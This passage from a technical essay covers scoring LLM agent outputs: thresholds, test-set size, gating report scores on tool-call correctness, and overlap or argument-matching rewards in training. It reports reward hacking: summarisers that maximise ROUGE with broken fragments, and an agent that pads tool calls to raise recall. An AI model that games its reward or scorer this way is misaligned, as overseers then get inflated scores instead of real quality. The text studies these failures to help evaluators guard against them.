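The best threshold rises with the penalty for a false pass and also depends on how common wrong outputs are. In this sample, 40% are wrong. If only 5% were wrong in normal use, a threshold of 0.4 would give the lowest total penalty even when each false pass has a penalty of 10, because there would be few wrong outputs to let through.

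If the scorer gives a real probability q that an output is correct, the developer doesn't need the table. Passing the output has an expected cost of (1 − q) times the cost of a false pass, and failing it has an expected cost of q times the cost of a false fail. It is therefore cheaper to pass the output when:

```
q > cost of false pass / (cost of false pass + cost of false fail)
```

If passing a wrong output is 10 times as bad as rejecting a correct one, an output should pass only if q, the probability that it is correct, is above 0.91. This rule can't be applied directly to ROUGE scores, because a ROUGE score of 0.91 doesn't mean a 91% chance of being correct.

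One false pass among 80 wrong outputs at a threshold of 0.8 is also weak evidence, because the true rate could be as high as 7%. A threshold usually performs better on the outputs used to choose it than on new ones, so the developer should keep some labeled outputs back for a final test. Agarwal and colleagues calibrated their router's probabilities on half of their validation data, chose its thresholds on the other half, and reported results on a separate test set.

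### How many test cases a comparison needs

Even with a perfect scorer, a pass rate measured on a small test set is uncertain. If an agent passes 70% of its cases, the 95% margin of error is about ±13 percentage points with 50 cases and ±4 points with 500. For the difference in pass rate between two such agents, each tested on its own 50 cases, the margin is about ±18 points.

Running both agents on the same tasks helps because the developer can ignore the tasks on which they get the same result. But 50 tasks are still very few. A gap of 10 points is only five tasks. Even if one agent won all five tasks on which they differed, two equally good agents would produce a split that one-sided about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% cutoff.

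Enabe used only 50 questions, with one run each, for every comparison between his agent design and the older one. He warns that differences below about 10 points may not be significant. Eight of the 24 comparisons had differences smaller than that, including five of the 16 that the new design won.

A larger test set wouldn't fix errors in the scorer. In one of Enabe's comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0 on exact match when it used the older design to answer real Google queries. A model that strong would almost certainly get some right, so the scorer was probably rejecting correct answers because of their form. With 5,000 questions, the score would still be close to 0, and the margin of error would be misleadingly small.

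### Requiring the call to pass first

An agent's output often has several scores, and averaging them can hide a serious error. Suppose an agent sells 150 OMEG shares instead of buying them, then sends a report identical to the reference: "Your order for 150 shares of Omega Industries was placed at $457.23." The report's ROUGE-1 is still 1, because the wording doesn't include whether the order was to buy or sell.

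| Run | Call score | Report score | Average | If the call must pass first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct order, paraphrased report | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.74 | Report score of 0.48 |
| Opposite trade, report identical to reference | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.88 | Fail |

The call scores here give credit for each correct argument. With a threshold of 0.8 on the average, the run with the opposite trade passes and the run with the correct order fails. If the call earned credit only when every argument was correct, the wrong run's average would drop to 0.50, which would still pass at a threshold of 0.5.

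The scorer can prevent this by requiring the call or the final state to pass first, as Tool-Veritas does with its state checks. The report then needs its own threshold or judge, since 0.48 is a low score for a correct paraphrase.

The developer has to apply the same rule to each run before averaging over the test set. If 90% of calls pass and 90% of reports pass, both could pass in anywhere from 80% to 90% of runs.

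### ROUGE as a training reward

A scorer's faults matter more in training, because a model can learn to exploit them. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) compared news summarisers trained to imitate reference summaries, to maximise ROUGE-L, or to do both. People rated summaries of 100 articles on a scale of 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote them.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
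|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 38.3 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.2 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on ROUGE-L had the highest ROUGE score and the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about a Formula 1 race ended in fragments such as "The race." and "And.", yet it scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the imitation model's summary. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off abruptly.

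*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) found a similar problem without further training, by generating many summaries and keeping the highest-scoring one. Selecting by ROUGE stopped improving quality sooner, and at a much lower level, than selecting by a reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences. ROUGE agreed with people on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from an ordinary model, but only about 50%, the level of chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

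Other measures have similar side effects. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) tried BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE as rewards for answering spoken questions. Training with each reward gave the best result on that measure but usually lowered scores on the others.

The best evidence for overlap rewards comes from *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which used BLEU to train models to follow general instructions. On four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.3 before training, 40.0 after training to imitate references, 44.6 with BLEU as the reward and 45.9 with a reward model. People rated replies from the BLEU and reward-model versions about equally.

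These results depended on good references. When a strong model wrote the reference, BLEU agreed with people's preferences more than 72% of the time. When a very small model wrote it, agreement fell to 61%, which was worse than always choosing the longer reply (65%). BLEU also did poorly on maths, and most of the training data consisted of writing tasks. ROUGE-L agreed with people about as well as BLEU did, but Chang and colleagues didn't train a model with it.

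The newer models may have avoided broken sentences because they could already write fluently and were trained for only one pass over 5,000 prompts. In any case, writing helpful replies to general requests is a different goal from writing accurate reports. The stock report with "not" added would still get a higher overlap reward than the correct paraphrase.

### Argument matching as a training reward

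Rewards for tool calls can also be exploited. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on chemistry questions that needed 3.15 calls on average. One reward measured only recall, the share of reference calls that the agent made with the right arguments. The agent learned to make 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without answering. When F1, which penalises extra calls, replaced recall, the agent averaged 3.06 calls and always finished.

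They also tried adding a reward for repeating the tools' results exactly in the answer. Only 57% of the numbers matched exactly, although 92% were within 1%, so the reward often penalized harmless rounding. This version was the least stable of the F1 versions during training.

A reward can also leave out the most important part of a tool call. In *Synthesize and Reward* (2026), one component compares the function and its argument names but not the argument values, so it would give full marks to an order to sell when the correct order was to buy.

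Studies differ on whether partial credit or an all-or-nothing reward works better. Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *MATCH*, argue that adding up separate scores, as *ToolRL* (2025) does, can give credit for the arguments in a call to the wrong function. Their reward gives credit for arguments only if the function is right, and for values only if the argument names are also right.

| Reward | API-Bank score with selected examples | With all examples |
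|---|---|---|
| Each part must be right before the next counts | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Separate scores added together | 65.3% | 64.3% |
| All or nothing | 64.8% | 60.5% |

The columns compare training that concentrated on examples of suitable difficulty with training that used every example. Requiring each part in turn gave the best results in both columns. Its lead over adding the scores was about seven points when training concentrated on suitable examples and two when it used all of them.

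This reward would still be an unsafe test of whether a call is acceptable. An order to sell would earn 0.7 out of 1 for its function and argument names. Extra calls carry no penalty, so an agent that placed the right order and then sold everything else would get full marks.

*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (2025) found the opposite about partial credit. On one part of BFCL, the model trained with its best all-or-nothing reward scored 89.3%, compared with 88.5% for the better of two partial rewards. The paper attributes the difference to models exploiting partial credit. The partial rewards gave points for the format or function name even when the rest of the call was wrong, so the result doesn't rule out a reward like the one in *MATCH*.

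Higher scores for tool calls don't guarantee better answers either. When Dariani and colleagues added reinforcement learning to a Llama model that had already been trained on examples, its F1 for choosing tools rose from 94.8 to 95.9, but its share of correct final answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%. The test had 200 questions, so the fall could be due to chance, and the two Qwen models improved on both measures. But the reward didn't depend on the final answer, so it wouldn't have discouraged a real decline.

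Laskar and colleagues used the same scoring function for the reward and the final test. Even with this advantage, reinforcement learning alone gave the best result in only two of 18 comparisons on the kind of data used for training, while learning from examples did so in 15. If the shared function accepts a wrong value, training can teach the model to produce that value, and the test will count it as an improvement. A state check or new human labels could reveal this, but labels from before training can't, because the model may have learned since then to produce exactly the wrong outputs that the scorer accepts.
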